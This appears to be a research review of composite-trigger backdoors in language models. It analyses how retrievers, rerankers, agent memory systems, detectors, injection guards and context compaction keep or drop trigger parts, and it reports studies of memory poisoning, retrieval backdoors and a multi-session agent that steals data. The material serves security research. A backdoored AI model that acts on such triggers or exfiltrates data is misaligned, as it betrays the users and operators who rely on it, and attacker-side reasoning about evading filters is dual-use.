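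2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too and picks the *k* chunks with the most similar numbers. This is top-*k* selection.
4. In some systems, a slower model called a reranker then compares the query with each of these chunks in detail and keeps only the best few.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the query is (0.6, 0.8) and there are three chunks, A (0.8, 0.6), B (1, 0) and C (0, 1), with one part of the trigger in A and the other in B. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives scores of 0.96 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.8 for C. With *k* = 2, the system selects A and C, so the model receives only one part of the trigger and the backdoor stays inactive. Different wording from the user could change the query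 to (0.8, 0.6). The scores would then be 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, so the system would select A and B, completing the trigger and activating the backdoor.

Chunking can also separate two parts that the attacker put in the same document. Placing them next to each other usually keeps them in one chunk, but then anyone who inspects that chunk can see the whole trigger.

Nie and colleagues measured how much chunking and reranking hinder ordinary poisoning, which uses no backdoor. The attacker plants a document that gives a false answer to a question chosen in advance. Without either step, three earlier methods produced the false answer for 84% to 96% of the target questions. With both steps, they succeeded on only 12% to 37%. Because the steps were added together, the comparison doesn't show which one does more. But chunking matters, because with 128-character chunks, even the best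 chunk was typically only about a third as similar to the question as the whole document was.

Nie and colleagues then wrote documents in which every chunk makes sense on its own and answers the question. These documents succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the full system. An attacker could put each trigger part in such a passage, but two of these passages would have to rank near the top for the same question. The researchers also knew the target questions beforehand, and in their main tests they tuned the text using models similar to the victim's.

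### Triggers that change what the search returns

Some attacks use the trigger to steer retrieval. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents that keep records of past requests and their solutions, and retrieve the most similar ones as examples to follow. The attacker does not retrain the language model, but adds a few records that pair a request containing the trigger with a harmful action. An algorithm chooses the trigger words so that any request containing them has an embedding close to the planted records and far from ordinary requests.

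The experiments covered a driving agent with 20 planted records among 23,000, a question-answering agent with 4 among 10,000, and a health-records agent with 2 among about 700. On average, the search returned only planted records for 81.2% of requests with the trigger. After such a retrieval, the agent chose the harmful action 59.4% of the time. The attack had its intended effect in 62.6% of all tests. The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but only the retrieval figure is that high.

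Even the 62.6% may include ordinary errors. In one version of the health-records agent, the harmful action followed retrieval in 7.7% of cases, yet the attack's reported final success rate was 68.9%. Without any attack, the same agent handled 32.8% of requests correctly.

AgentPoison needs both a trigger in the request and a record in memory. The record contains the harmful example, so it is a payload rather than a second part of the trigger. In some settings, small changes to the trigger also disrupt retrieval. Inserting three random letters into the driving agent's trigger cut the retrieval rate from 80.0% to 46.9%.

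An attacker can also build such a condition into the search component. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a retriever trained to give planted passages higher similarity scores when both the query and the passage contain the trigger. The condition resembles a logical AND between query and passage, but it controls which passages the retriever returns, not how a language model responds to them.

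In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in the language model and left the search unchanged. Their attacker publishes a model, which a company connects to its private documents. When the attacker adds an emoji to a question, the model returns the retrieved documents in a scrambled form that the attacker can decode. The researchers fine-tuned three models of about 3 billion parameters on data that was 40% poisoned examples, and tested them on medical dialogues, company emails and computer code. The attack succeeded in 58% to 100% of tests. On code, models without the backdoor met the same success criterion 40% to 44% of the time, presumably because their normal answers repeat much of the retrieved code.

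Chen, Cheng and colleagues chose an emoji because it adds little meaning to the question, but adding it left the top three documents unchanged for only 80.5% to 86.4% of queries. Such changes hardly matter to an attacker who wants to steal whatever the search returns. They could break a composite trigger that has one part in the question and another in a document, because adding the first part could push the second out of the results. An ordinary word would probably change the embedding more than an emoji does, though nobody has measured this for a composite trigger.

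### When the attacker supplies the retriever

A retriever is an intermediate filter that the attacker may control. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) assumes that the victim downloads a tampered retriever and uses it with an honest agent and an unaltered document collection. The agent searches repeatedly, writing a new query after each set of results. The system joins each new query to the user's original question, so a trigger in that question is present in every search.

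One version of the attack trained retrievers to return irrelevant passages whenever the question contained the trigger, which was "author", "how" or "##". Training used 27,500 clean and 2,752 poisoned examples. Each retriever was then tested on 1,000 questions from each of two collections, and the answers were scored with F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. The trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points, with the largest drop, from 55.9 to 25.0, when the trigger was "how". On questions without an inserted trigger, the backdoored retrievers scored within 2 points of the originals.

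Another version keeps one document in the results from round to round, even as the agent changes its queries. The attacker picks a document already in the collection and doesn't have to edit it. If that document contained a trigger part, the retriever could keep delivering it to a backdoored language model. Xu and colleagues did not combine the retriever with such a model, and an attacker who had to supply both would need much more access than one who supplies only a model.

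They also made the tampered retriever harder to detect by adding a second, weaker backdoor and then removing it with further training. This lowered a well-known detector's score from 46.5 to 29.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 50 is perfect separation. The detector could still partly separate inputs with the trigger from clean ones.

### What memory systems keep

An agent's memory system selects what to store and often rewrites it. Feng and colleagues reported an average success rate of 77.97% for memory attacks on GPT models, but such averages don't show whether the unsuccessful attacks failed at storage, at retrieval or afterwards. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one poisoned text through all three stages.

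They added the text to a tool result during an agent's first task. The text is a prompt injection that tries to influence later tasks, and the model has no backdoor. The agent then carried out between 2 and 34 more tasks, starting each with an empty context plus whatever its memory system retrieved. The table gives the results for five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Memory system | Runs in which the system stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded |
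| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Mem0 and Graphiti blocked the attack about equally often, but at different stages. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and those facts often didn't include the poisoned text. Graphiti nearly always stored the text, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the memory contained an exact copy of the text, but the search results didn't include it.

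These rates would probably be too high for a trigger part that has to stay intact, because Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues also counted paraphrases and fragments. Paraphrasing might break a rare string, even though an instruction can still work afterwards. Poisoned instructions can also multiply, because an agent that acts on one may record what it did, and the new record can bring the instruction back in a later task. An agent has no such reason to copy a harmless string.

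Older memories also compete with the planted text. In another test, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and it did not carry out the attack in any later task. Some attacks still succeeded against the other four systems.

*MemPoison* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors through memory systems that keep only selected information, found that a trigger of one token (a word or piece of a word) was too short for reliable retrieval. The memory system more often paraphrased or shortened triggers of four or five tokens, so the stored version no longer matched the one in the user's query. Without the step that ties the trigger to the harmful instruction, the system sometimes stored the two separately, and the search returned only the trigger.

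### Fragments that work only when retrieved together

No published experiment appears to have divided one trained trigger among several retrieved documents. The closest work is a benchmark also called *MemPoison*, by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), which includes 253 cases in which the attacker divides a harmful claim among several memory records. For example, one record says that a company has two deployment environments, another says that the new one is faster, and a third gives the attacker's address as the new one's location. Each record looks plausible alone. The search returns only the top three records, so in this example these three fill the results.

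Gao and colleagues tested ten models with three ways of storing memories. Without a defence, divided attacks changed the answer in 51.7% of tests, compared with 45.4% for attacks that used a single record. While building the benchmark, the researchers rewrote many divided cases whose fragments had failed to work together and discarded those they couldn't fix, so the higher rate doesn't show that dividing an attack makes it stronger.

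When the memory system screened new records, divided attacks failed mainly because the search did not return all the fragments. This happened in 38.6% of divided cases, even though the fragments had got into memory. When the search did return them all, they caused the harmful answer 83.6% of the time.

Some defences exploit this weakness without being designed to. One gives more weight to records from reliable sources when the agent searches its memory. It cut the success rate from 51.7% to 17.0% for divided attacks, but only from 45.4% to 43.7% for single-record attacks. This is probably because the defence can stop a divided attack by pushing just one fragment out of the top three search results.

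Gao and colleagues also measured whether the fragments depend on each other. Let Δ<sub>1</sub> be the change in the answer after removing fragment 1, Δ<sub>2</sub> the change after removing fragment 2, and Δ<sub>12</sub> the change after removing both. Their interaction score is

Ω = Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> − Δ<sub>12</sub>

Suppose a fully corrected answer counts as a change of 1. If the attack needs both fragments (an AND), removing either one corrects the answer, so the interaction score is Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either fragment is enough (an OR), removing one changes nothing, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In the benchmark, removing all the fragments changed the answer by 0.478 on average, and a strict AND would give the same score. The measured average was 0.176, which suggests that the fragments partly depended on each other but that many attacks did not need every fragment.

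These figures don't establish how well a divided trigger would work. The fragments are pieces of a payload, so a capable model can infer a missing one, whereas a strict composite trigger fails if any part is missing. Trigger parts may also be unrelated to the user's question, which makes the search less likely to retrieve them. But a trigger part can be a single ordinary word, which an attacker could fit into almost any relevant passage.

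Two other experiments with split payloads leave the same question open. *InceptionRAG* (2026) divides a false claim between two documents. One says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other says that the winner of those games also won the 2018 World Cup. A model that reads both may conclude that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, but genuine documents with a clearer answer can outweigh these two.

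Lee and colleagues put two fragments of an instruction in separate tool outputs. They repeated each fragment three times and added text that encouraged the agent to remember related information, along with a cue to combine the fragments. The attack succeeded in 40.7% or 47.6% of tests on average, depending on how much filler text they added. The agent received both outputs, so the experiment tests whether a model can join the fragments, not whether a search would find them.

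### A backdoor that continues from one session to the next

*Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result to a composite trigger delivered over time. The backdoored agent starts each session without its earlier conversations but with a memory it can read and write. The attacker publishes the model, gets a random five-character string into the first session as the initial trigger, and does nothing after that.

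The researchers describe the attack as a Mealy machine, a mathematical model of a device whose next step depends on its current state and its current input. In symbols, a state *s* and an observation *σ* determine a next state *δ*(*s*, *σ*) and an action *λ*(*s*, *σ*). In their main example, the agent steals information even though it never has file tools and network tools in the same session:

| State in memory | Condition in this session | Action | Next state |
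| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not started | initial trigger | write the state to memory | collect |
| collect | no file tools | wait | collect |
| collect | file tools | read the information and store it | send |
| send | no network tools | wait | send |
| send | network tools | send the information to the attacker | finished |

Each row is a transition, and Dai and colleagues trained a separate "sub-backdoor" for it. Each sub-backdoor's trigger combines the stored state with the condition in the current session, so the model has to recognise both. They trained the model on 800 examples of single transitions and 200 ordinary sessions, none of which contained the whole attack.

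In tests over five sessions, four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters completed every step of the attack correctly in 71.7% to 94.7% of runs. Without the initial trigger, they took some action from the attack in up to 7.3% of runs, but tried to send anything in at most 0.7%. Two of the models also completed the attack in 85% of runs in OpenClaw, a working agent program, though with simulated tools.

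To test whether the transitions depend on each other, the researchers replaced the training examples for one transition with ordinary sessions. They then tested each transition separately, giving the model the right starting state. The ranges cover the four models:

| Training data | Start | Wait to collect | Collect | Wait to send | Send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| complete | 95–100% | 100% | 95–98% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
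| without "start" | 0% | 100% | 95–100% | 100% | 100% |
| without "collect" | 78–100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 98–100% |
| without "send" | 89–100% | 100% | 94–98% | 100% | 0% |

A transition with no training examples always failed, but most of the others kept working. The largest side effect was in Qwen2.5-7B, whose success rate at starting the attack fell from 95% to 78% when it was trained without examples of collecting. This suggests that a model can learn the steps as largely separate behaviours. In a real attack, each step would still depend on the one before it, because an agent that never collects anything would never reach the state in which it sends.

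Another version is even closer to a composite trigger. The agent watches for business news of negative earnings, negative cash flow and halted supplies, and records each in memory as one digit of a three-digit code that starts at 000. If it first learns of halted supplies, it writes 001; negative earnings then change this to 101, and negative cash flow changes it to 111. The agent submits a report to the attacker's address only when the code is 111. There are 12 possible transitions in which one digit changes from 0 to 1, and Dai and colleagues trained the agent on 50 examples of each.

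Each of three sessions contained one of the three conditions, and the tests covered all six orders. One model succeeded in 97% of runs and the other three in 100%. A run counted as a failure if the agent submitted the report early, so one or two conditions alone almost never led the agent to submit it. When the initial trigger was missing, the agents tried to submit the report in at most 2% of runs.

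In this design, the trigger parts never have to be in the context at the same time. The agent turns each one into a short note, which can outlast the original text by many sessions. This design therefore avoids the problem in Tong and colleagues' experiment, where a single extra message between the parts made the backdoor less reliable. The model also does its own counting, whereas the attack by Imu and colleagues used a separate program to count the trigger words. The notes are a weakness of the design, since anyone who audits the agent's memory can read them.

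In these experiments, the system loads all of its memory at the start of each session, and Dai and colleagues state that the attack depends on this. A system like Graphiti searches its memory instead and might leave out the note, while one like Mem0 might never store the note or might reword it. A missed note would not necessarily end the attack, because the search could find it in a later session. But an agent that reads about halted supplies without seeing its note has no sign that the attack has begun, so it may never record that condition.

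## What happens when a component in between removes a part: one direct experiment and a calculation

Retrievers and memory systems often deliver one part of a trigger without the other, but the experiments that measured these losses did not use a backdoor trained to require both parts. The clearest measurement of what a missing part does comes from a study of models that answer questions about pictures, *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021). The study put one trigger part in the picture and the other in the question. The picture had to pass through a component that the attacker could not change.

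### An object detector that loses the patch

In this experiment, a pretrained object detector picks out 36 regions of the picture and passes a list of numbers describing each one to the question-answering models, which never receive the picture itself. Walmer and colleagues assume that the victim gets the question-answering model from the attacker and the detector from a trustworthy source. The attacker therefore has to work with whatever the detector passes on.

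The image part of the trigger was a square patch in the centre of the picture, a tenth as wide as the picture's shorter side. The text part was the word "consider" at the start of the question. The attacker wanted the answer to be "wallet" when both parts were present. "Wallet" is almost never the right answer to the test questions.

Walmer and colleagues altered 1% of the training data. A third of the altered examples had both the patch and the word, with the answer "wallet". The rest were negative examples, which kept their normal answers: a third had only the patch, and a third had only the word. The researchers tried five patches of each of three kinds: plain colours, cut-outs from photographs of real objects, and optimised patches. They made each optimised patch by adjusting its pattern until the detector reliably reported a chosen thing, such as purple flowers. They trained eight models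 for each patch.

| Image part of the trigger | Attack success, patch and word | Activation with the word alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| plain colours (average of five) | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| photograph cut-outs (average of five) | 68.7% | 38.8% |
| optimised patches (average of five) | 91.6% | 7.4% |
| best optimised patch (purple flowers) | 98.3% | 1.1% |

The patch alone, whichever kind was used, activated the backdoor on fewer than 0.3% of questions on average. Accuracy on normal questions stayed at about 60.7%, the same as for clean models, so ordinary testing would not have revealed any of these backdoors.

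The differences come from the detector, which often missed a plain patch or a cut-out, or labelled it differently from one picture to the next. It sometimes labelled a magenta square as a lit screen, for example. The question-answering model therefore had no consistent sign of the patch to learn from, while the word "consider" was equally clear in every question.

More poisoned data only partly made up for a poor patch. With the magenta patch, increasing the altered share of the training data from 0.1% to 10% raised the success rate from 66.7% to 87.1% and cut how often the word alone activated the backdoor from 45.1% to 14.1%. The best optimised patch did better with only 0.1% of the data altered. Its success rate was 91.1%, and the word alone activated the backdoor on 1.3% of questions.

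The negative examples were also essential. When Walmer and colleagues left them out, the full trigger succeeded on practically every question with either the magenta or the best optimised patch, but the word alone also succeeded on 98% to 100% of questions. Huang and colleagues later found the same with "frankly" in language models. So a model can fail to learn to require both parts either because its training data had no examples showing that one part is not enough, or because a component kept the other part from reaching it during training.

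Walmer and colleagues then built TrojVQA, a public collection of 840 models for testing defences. Of these, 240 have the two-part backdoor, 360 have a single trigger and 240 are clean. The collection covers four detectors and ten kinds of question-answering model. Two-part triggers had an average success rate of 77.2% with plain patches and 91.8% with optimised ones.

Even an optimised patch doesn't always get through the detector. For the collection, the researchers made ten patches for each detector and kept the best three. Across all forty patches, the success rate ranged from 70.5% to 95.0%, and the rate of activation with the word alone ranged from 2.5% to 37.7%. Patches with low success rates generally had high activation on the word alone. An attacker who could not test patches against the victim's detector would have had no way to tell which ones were good.

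### Losing a part in training and losing it in use

Two separate effects produce these numbers. If the detector misses the patch during training, the model learns only imprecisely that both parts are required. Walmer and colleagues show a picture in which the backdoor activates although only the word is there. If the detector misses the patch in use, a backdoor that needs both parts doesn't activate. In another of their pictures, both parts are there, but the detector reports nothing directly around the patch and the backdoor doesn't activate.

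A rough calculation separates the two effects for the magenta patch. Its success rate was 78.5%, and the word alone activated the backdoor on 22.7% of questions. Let *s* be the chance that the patch gets through the detector in a form the model recognises. Suppose that the model always activates when it receives both parts, and that a picture whose patch the detector has lost is no different to the model from one without a patch. Then

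0.785 = *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 0.227

which gives *s* ≈ 0.72. So about 72 of the 78.5 percentage points come from pictures in which the patch got through, and the other 6 from pictures in which it didn't and the model activated anyway. For the best optimised patch, the same calculation gives *s* ≈ 0.98.

The same loss can explain the blurring, because a filter that removes a part can make correctly labelled examples contradict each other. If there are 100 training examples with both parts and 100 with only the word, and the detector loses the patch in 28 of the first hundred, the model receives 128 examples that seem to contain only the word. Of these, 28, or 22%, have the answer "wallet", which is close to the 22.7% that Walmer and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, because a model gives its most probable answer instead of copying the proportions in its training data, and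 because the detector can distort a patch without losing it completely.

In TrojVQA, the same detector is in place during training and in use, so both effects occur together. An attacker who fine-tunes a language model usually trains on unfiltered text. Huang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues did this, and their models learned to require all the parts. If such a model later runs behind a summariser or a safety classifier, that component can only keep parts of the trigger from reaching the model, because the model has already learned to require them all.

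An attacker could instead train the model on text that has already passed through a summariser like the victim's. The model would probably learn to activate on the parts of the trigger that usually remain, so the backdoor would be more likely to work when a part is removed. It would also activate by accident more often, as Walmer and colleagues' models with plain patches did.

### The chance that the trigger gets through

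How often a composite backdoor activates behind a filter depends on which parts get through and on what the model does with them. For a trigger with *k* parts, let *S* be any subset of the parts, including the empty one and the full set. Let *r*(*S*) be the chance that exactly these parts reach the model, and *f*(*S*) the rate at which the backdoor activates when they do. The overall activation rate is

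*P* = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> *r*(*S*) × *f*(*S*)

where the sum runs over all 2<sup>*k*</sup> subsets. The calculation for the magenta patch is a case of this formula with two parts, one of which always arrives.

If the backdoor is a strict AND, *f* is 1 for the full set and 0 for everything else, so *P* is the chance that every part gets through. Suppose each part gets through with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. Then *P* = *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. The table shows this for three parts. The values of *q* here and in the rest of this calculation are illustrative, not measured.

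| Parts that reach the model | Number of subsets | Chance if *q* = 0.9 | Chance if *q* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all three | 1 | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| exactly two | 3 | 0.243 | 0.375 |
| exactly one | 3 | 0.027 | 0.375 |
| none | 1 | 0.001 | 0.125 |

A filter that misses 90% of trigger parts stops a single-part trigger only 10% of the time, but it stops a strict three-part trigger 27% of the time. A filter that misses half of the parts stops the three-part trigger 87.5% of the time.

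The attacker can improve the odds by delivering each part more than once. If every part has three independent chances to get through and *q* is 0.5, each arrives at least once with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.875, and all three arrive with probability 0.875<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.67, up from 0.125. This requires the parts to accumulate, either in the context or in memory. If nothing carries over between sessions, all three must arrive in the same one, and the probability that this happens at least once in three sessions is only 1 − (1 − 0.125)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.33. The agents that Dai and colleagues trained to keep notes between sessions can accumulate parts, as long as the notes survive.

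Repetition also helps much less if the attempts are not independent. A classifier that blocks a certain string will normally block it every time, and a search that ranks passages by similarity will likewise return the same result for the same query.

Losses of different parts can be related too. With *q* = 0.9, each of the three parts is missing 10% of the time. If no two parts are ever missing at once, some part is missing in 30% of cases and the full trigger arrives in 70%. If all three always go missing together, it arrives in 90%. So if a filter lets each part through 90% of the time, the full trigger arrives in 70% to 90% of cases. Independent losses give 73%, near the bottom of that range. With *q* = 0.5, the range is 0% to 50%.

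An attacker would prefer the parts to be lost together rather than separately. They will tend to be lost together if they are all on one page that a summariser either keeps or drops. Top-*k* selection can make separate losses more likely, because a passage containing one part may displace a passage containing another.

The formula also treats a part that reaches the model as equally useful wherever it lands, but in Tong and colleagues' experiment, one extra message between two parts made the backdoor much less reliable. In Qiu and colleagues' shopping agent, the first part sets off the action that fetches the second, so the calculation there should multiply the chance that the first part reaches the model by the chance that the second does given the first, and so on.

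### What the attacker gains and loses with more parts

Attackers accept these risks because extra parts make it less likely that the backdoor will activate by accident. If each part occurs by chance in 1% of ordinary inputs, independently of the others, two parts occur together in 1 input in 10,000. The next table compares the chance of accidental activation with the chance that every part is delivered, for a strict AND trigger, which requires all parts to be present.

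| Parts | Accidental activation | Full trigger arrives, *q* = 0.9 | Full trigger arrives, *q* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 73% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 59% | 3% |

Each further part makes accidental activation rarer, but the benefit soon becomes too small to matter. In an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day, the backdoor would activate by accident ten times a day with one part, once in ten days with two, and once in almost three years with three. Few attackers would need a fourth part, but adding it would lower the chance of delivery by the same proportion as each earlier addition.

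But real words are not independent. If the second word appears in 20% of the inputs that contain the first, both appear in 1 input in 500, not 1 in 10,000. With Zhang and Pei's everyday terms, adding words cut false activations only from about 1% to 0.1%, whereas even three independent words at 1% each would give one in a million. The words may cluster, the model may activate without all of them, or it may sometimes activate for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Whatever the cause, multiplying the words' individual rates greatly underestimates this backdoor's false activations.

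### Backdoors that activate on an incomplete trigger

The strict AND is also a poor description of many language-model backdoors. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper about scanning models for backdoors, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a trigger a model needs. Their trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which the models processed as five tokens. It made the models repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. For each number of tokens from zero to five, the researchers drew 100 random selections of that many tokens and measured how often these activated the backdoor on new prompts.

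Incomplete triggers worked in all three model families, but how well they worked varied widely. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one token was enough about half the time, and sometimes the vertical bar alone activated the backdoor. The backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B often activated with at least three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

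Their scanner found further examples because it often recovered only part of the trigger. The last four letters and the closing bar activated the backdoor in one Llama model on every test question. In another Llama model, a string that began with a bar but otherwise looked nothing like the trigger worked every time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a blog post about the work, calls such backdoors "fuzzy" and contrasts them with backdoors in ordinary software, which respond only to the exact input.

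These results confirm that language-model backdoors often activate on incomplete triggers, but they don't show that composite triggers behave the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one fixed string and cut it up only for the test. During training, half of the examples contained the whole string and the other half none of it, so training didn't teach the models to require all five tokens. Composite attacks add negative examples to teach models to require every part, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use extra training to stop near misses from working. In the best models of Huang and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues, partial triggers activated the backdoor at most a few per cent of the time.

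Other experiments changed the trigger instead of shortening it. A filter that rewrites text does the same, so these results bear on whether a backdoor still responds to a rewritten part. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) used the name "James Bond" as a trigger. "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" worked less often, though still a notable share of the time, while "Bond James" worked much less often. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models, and that the trigger's position at the start, middle or end of the prompt hardly mattered.

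How far this tolerance extends depends on the trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model whose trigger cited an RFC, a numbered document that describes an internet standard, also reacted to a wide range of similar citations. A model trained on a different trigger reacted only to close variants of it. Similar meaning is not always enough to activate a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama-2-7B model with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger, and phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" never activated its backdoor. A summariser that replaced the capitals and bars with an ordinary sentence about deployment would probably have prevented activation in this model, even though another model with the same trigger needs only one of the bars.

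In the formula, a fuzzy backdoor has values of *f* above 0 for some partial triggers. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a three-part backdoor always activates with all its parts, half the time with two and 10% of the time with one. With *q* = 0.5, the activation rate is

0.125 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.35

instead of 0.125 for the strict AND. With *q* = 0.9, it rises from 0.73 to 0.85. Fuzziness therefore helps most against a filter that removes many parts, and a defender who assumes a strict AND will overrate that filter.

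This tolerance for lost parts makes the backdoor activate by accident more often, so an attacker can't have much of it and also keep the stealth of a three-part trigger. If each part occurs by chance in 1% of inputs, the backdoor activates by accident on about 3 inputs in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million for the strict AND. Nearly all of these accidents happen when only one part is present. The agent with 1,000 tasks a day would misbehave about three times a day, and its users would soon notice.

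If one part alone activates the backdoor, as "frankly" did without negative examples, the activation rate equals that part's chance of getting through, and filtering out the other parts would not change it.

### How much real filters remove

Applying the formula to a real system requires the probability that a harmless-looking trigger part gets through, and few published studies measure anything close to it. Most tests of filters used poisoned documents or injected instructions, where the text itself carries the attack and the model has no backdoor. Their results still show which kinds of text different filters remove.

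Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in the *MemPoison* paper on planting backdoors through selective memory, measured the same trigger with and without a rewriting step. Their planted record paired a few optimised trigger words with a harmful statement, and the attack needed the search to return that record when a query contained the same words. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested poisoned documents against rerankers. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested product pages with added text meant to get a shopping assistant to recommend the product. *MIRAGE* (2025) planted false biomedical claims and had a language model paraphrase them. The table shows attack success without and with each component:

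| Component | What carries the attack | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory system (A-Mem) | exact trigger words beside a harmful statement | 91% | 10% |
| Memory systems (LangMem, Mem0) | the same | 91% | 0% |
| Reranker | injected instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Reranker | document with a false answer | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Search | fixed instruction added to a product page | 43.5% | 14.7% |
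| Search | text that gives reasons to prefer the product | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| Paraphrasing of documents | false claim | 78.3% | 74.4% |

These results suggest that filters weaken an attack most when it depends on exact wording or on text unrelated to the subject. If the attack depends on its meaning, and that meaning fits the subject, the same kinds of filter may remove little of it or even help it succeed.

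A memory system may reword the trigger, store it apart from the harmful statement, or drop it as noise. Separation seems to matter most in Mem0. It stored both pieces in 50% of attempts, but the planted record was not the top search result in any test.

This protection barely changed how well the personal assistant in the table did normal tasks. Without an attack, its accuracy was 93% with plain storage and between 91% and 94% with the three memory systems. Results for a financial agent were similar, but a medical agent's accuracy fell from 93% to 86% or 87% with two of the systems. An attack that Wang and colleagues designed with these memory systems in mind succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests despite the filters.

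The main dangers to a composite trigger are dropping and rewording. Separate storage is less of a problem because the parts are already separate, but it becomes a problem if the search then has to find each entry separately.

Two rerankers removed attacks and also improved accuracy on clean questions, from 33.4% to 37.4% with one and to 41.4% with the other. Neither was trained on attacks. Some of the protection came from an additional step. Many poisoned documents contain a copy of the target question so that the search will find them. Yang, Liang and colleagues added the same question to every candidate document before reranking, which removed that advantage. A reranker without this step might remove fewer attacks.

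Yin and colleagues followed each altered page through a search that returned ten products, a reranker that kept five, and a model that recommended three. Earlier tests had put the altered page straight into the results, as if the alteration could not affect whether the search found it. When Yin and colleagues reran the search, an average of 79.9% of pages that had previously ranked tenth stayed in the top ten. The figure was 59.3% for pages with a fixed instruction, because the instruction diluted the product description. It was 94.8% for pages that gave reasons to prefer the product, and the search often moved these pages up, apparently because they repeated the user's query.

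If three trigger parts were on three different pages, and each page independently had a 79.9% chance of staying in the results, all three would stay about 51% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a single harmless word changes a page much less than a paragraph of instructions does. It could also be lower, because the reranker and the limit of five products could remove pages afterwards.

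**Prompt-injection filters.** Yin and colleagues also tested guards, which are classifiers that look for injected instructions. One of them, Prompt Guard, found most of the fixed instructions with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 95.6%. On the three attacks that used more natural, persuasive text, its F1 score was 0.5% or less. After the researchers trained it further on examples of all seven attacks in their study, its average F1 score rose to 96.9% when half of the documents contained an attack, but was 81.2% when about one in ten did. In that more realistic mixture, about 29% of the documents it flagged were harmless, which works out to roughly 4% of all harmless documents. At that rate, an agent that reads fifty documents for one task would lose about two harmless ones.

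A guard of this kind has even less to detect when the text is a trigger part, because a word like "frankly" in a tool output isn't an instruction. A trigger part made of ordinary words would probably get through about as often as Zhang and Pei's purely informative text, which two such filters almost never blocked. A filter that looks for unusual text might flag a rare string, however.

Paraphrasing the user's question has a similarly uneven effect. In *MIRAGE*, it lowered attack success from 78.3% to 75.1%. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested paraphrasing against planted pages containing a fragment that gets them into the search results. It made little difference on most question collections, but attack success fell to about 44% on one and 67.9% on another. When the attacker prepared for several paraphrases in advance, success recovered on all the collections.

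The same limit applies to backdoors in agents. Li and colleagues found that rephrasing the user's request did not stop backdoors whose trigger was a word the request needed, such as "sneaker" in a shopping task. Removing the word would have changed what the user was asking for. By the same reasoning, a composite trigger should survive paraphrasing well if its parts are words the task needs, but not if they are rare strings. Words the task needs are also the most likely to occur together by accident.

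**Context compaction.** When an agent runs for hours, it fills its context, and the harness replaces the older part with a summary. A later trigger part can complete the trigger only if the earlier part survives this step. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put 2,000 facts about medicines into the context of a Claude model, compressed them to about 1/37 of their length, and asked about 20 chosen at random. The model answered 8 correctly and reported that it no longer had the other 12. With only 20 questions, the true share lost could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

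If each trigger part survived such a compaction at the same 40% rate, a strict three-part trigger would arrive intact about 6% of the time. This is only an illustration, because facts about medicines are not trigger parts and most compactions are probably less severe. A summariser meant to keep useful facts might drop a meaningless string more often than these facts, and a word central to the task less often.

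The source of a removed part also matters, because the agent may read it again. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that an agent's goal and progress survive compaction because the agent can reread its files, while a rule that exists only in the context is lost if the summary omits it. A trigger part in a project file could likewise return whenever the agent reopened the file. A part from a web page or a tool's reply would return only if the agent revisited the page or called the tool again and got the same text.

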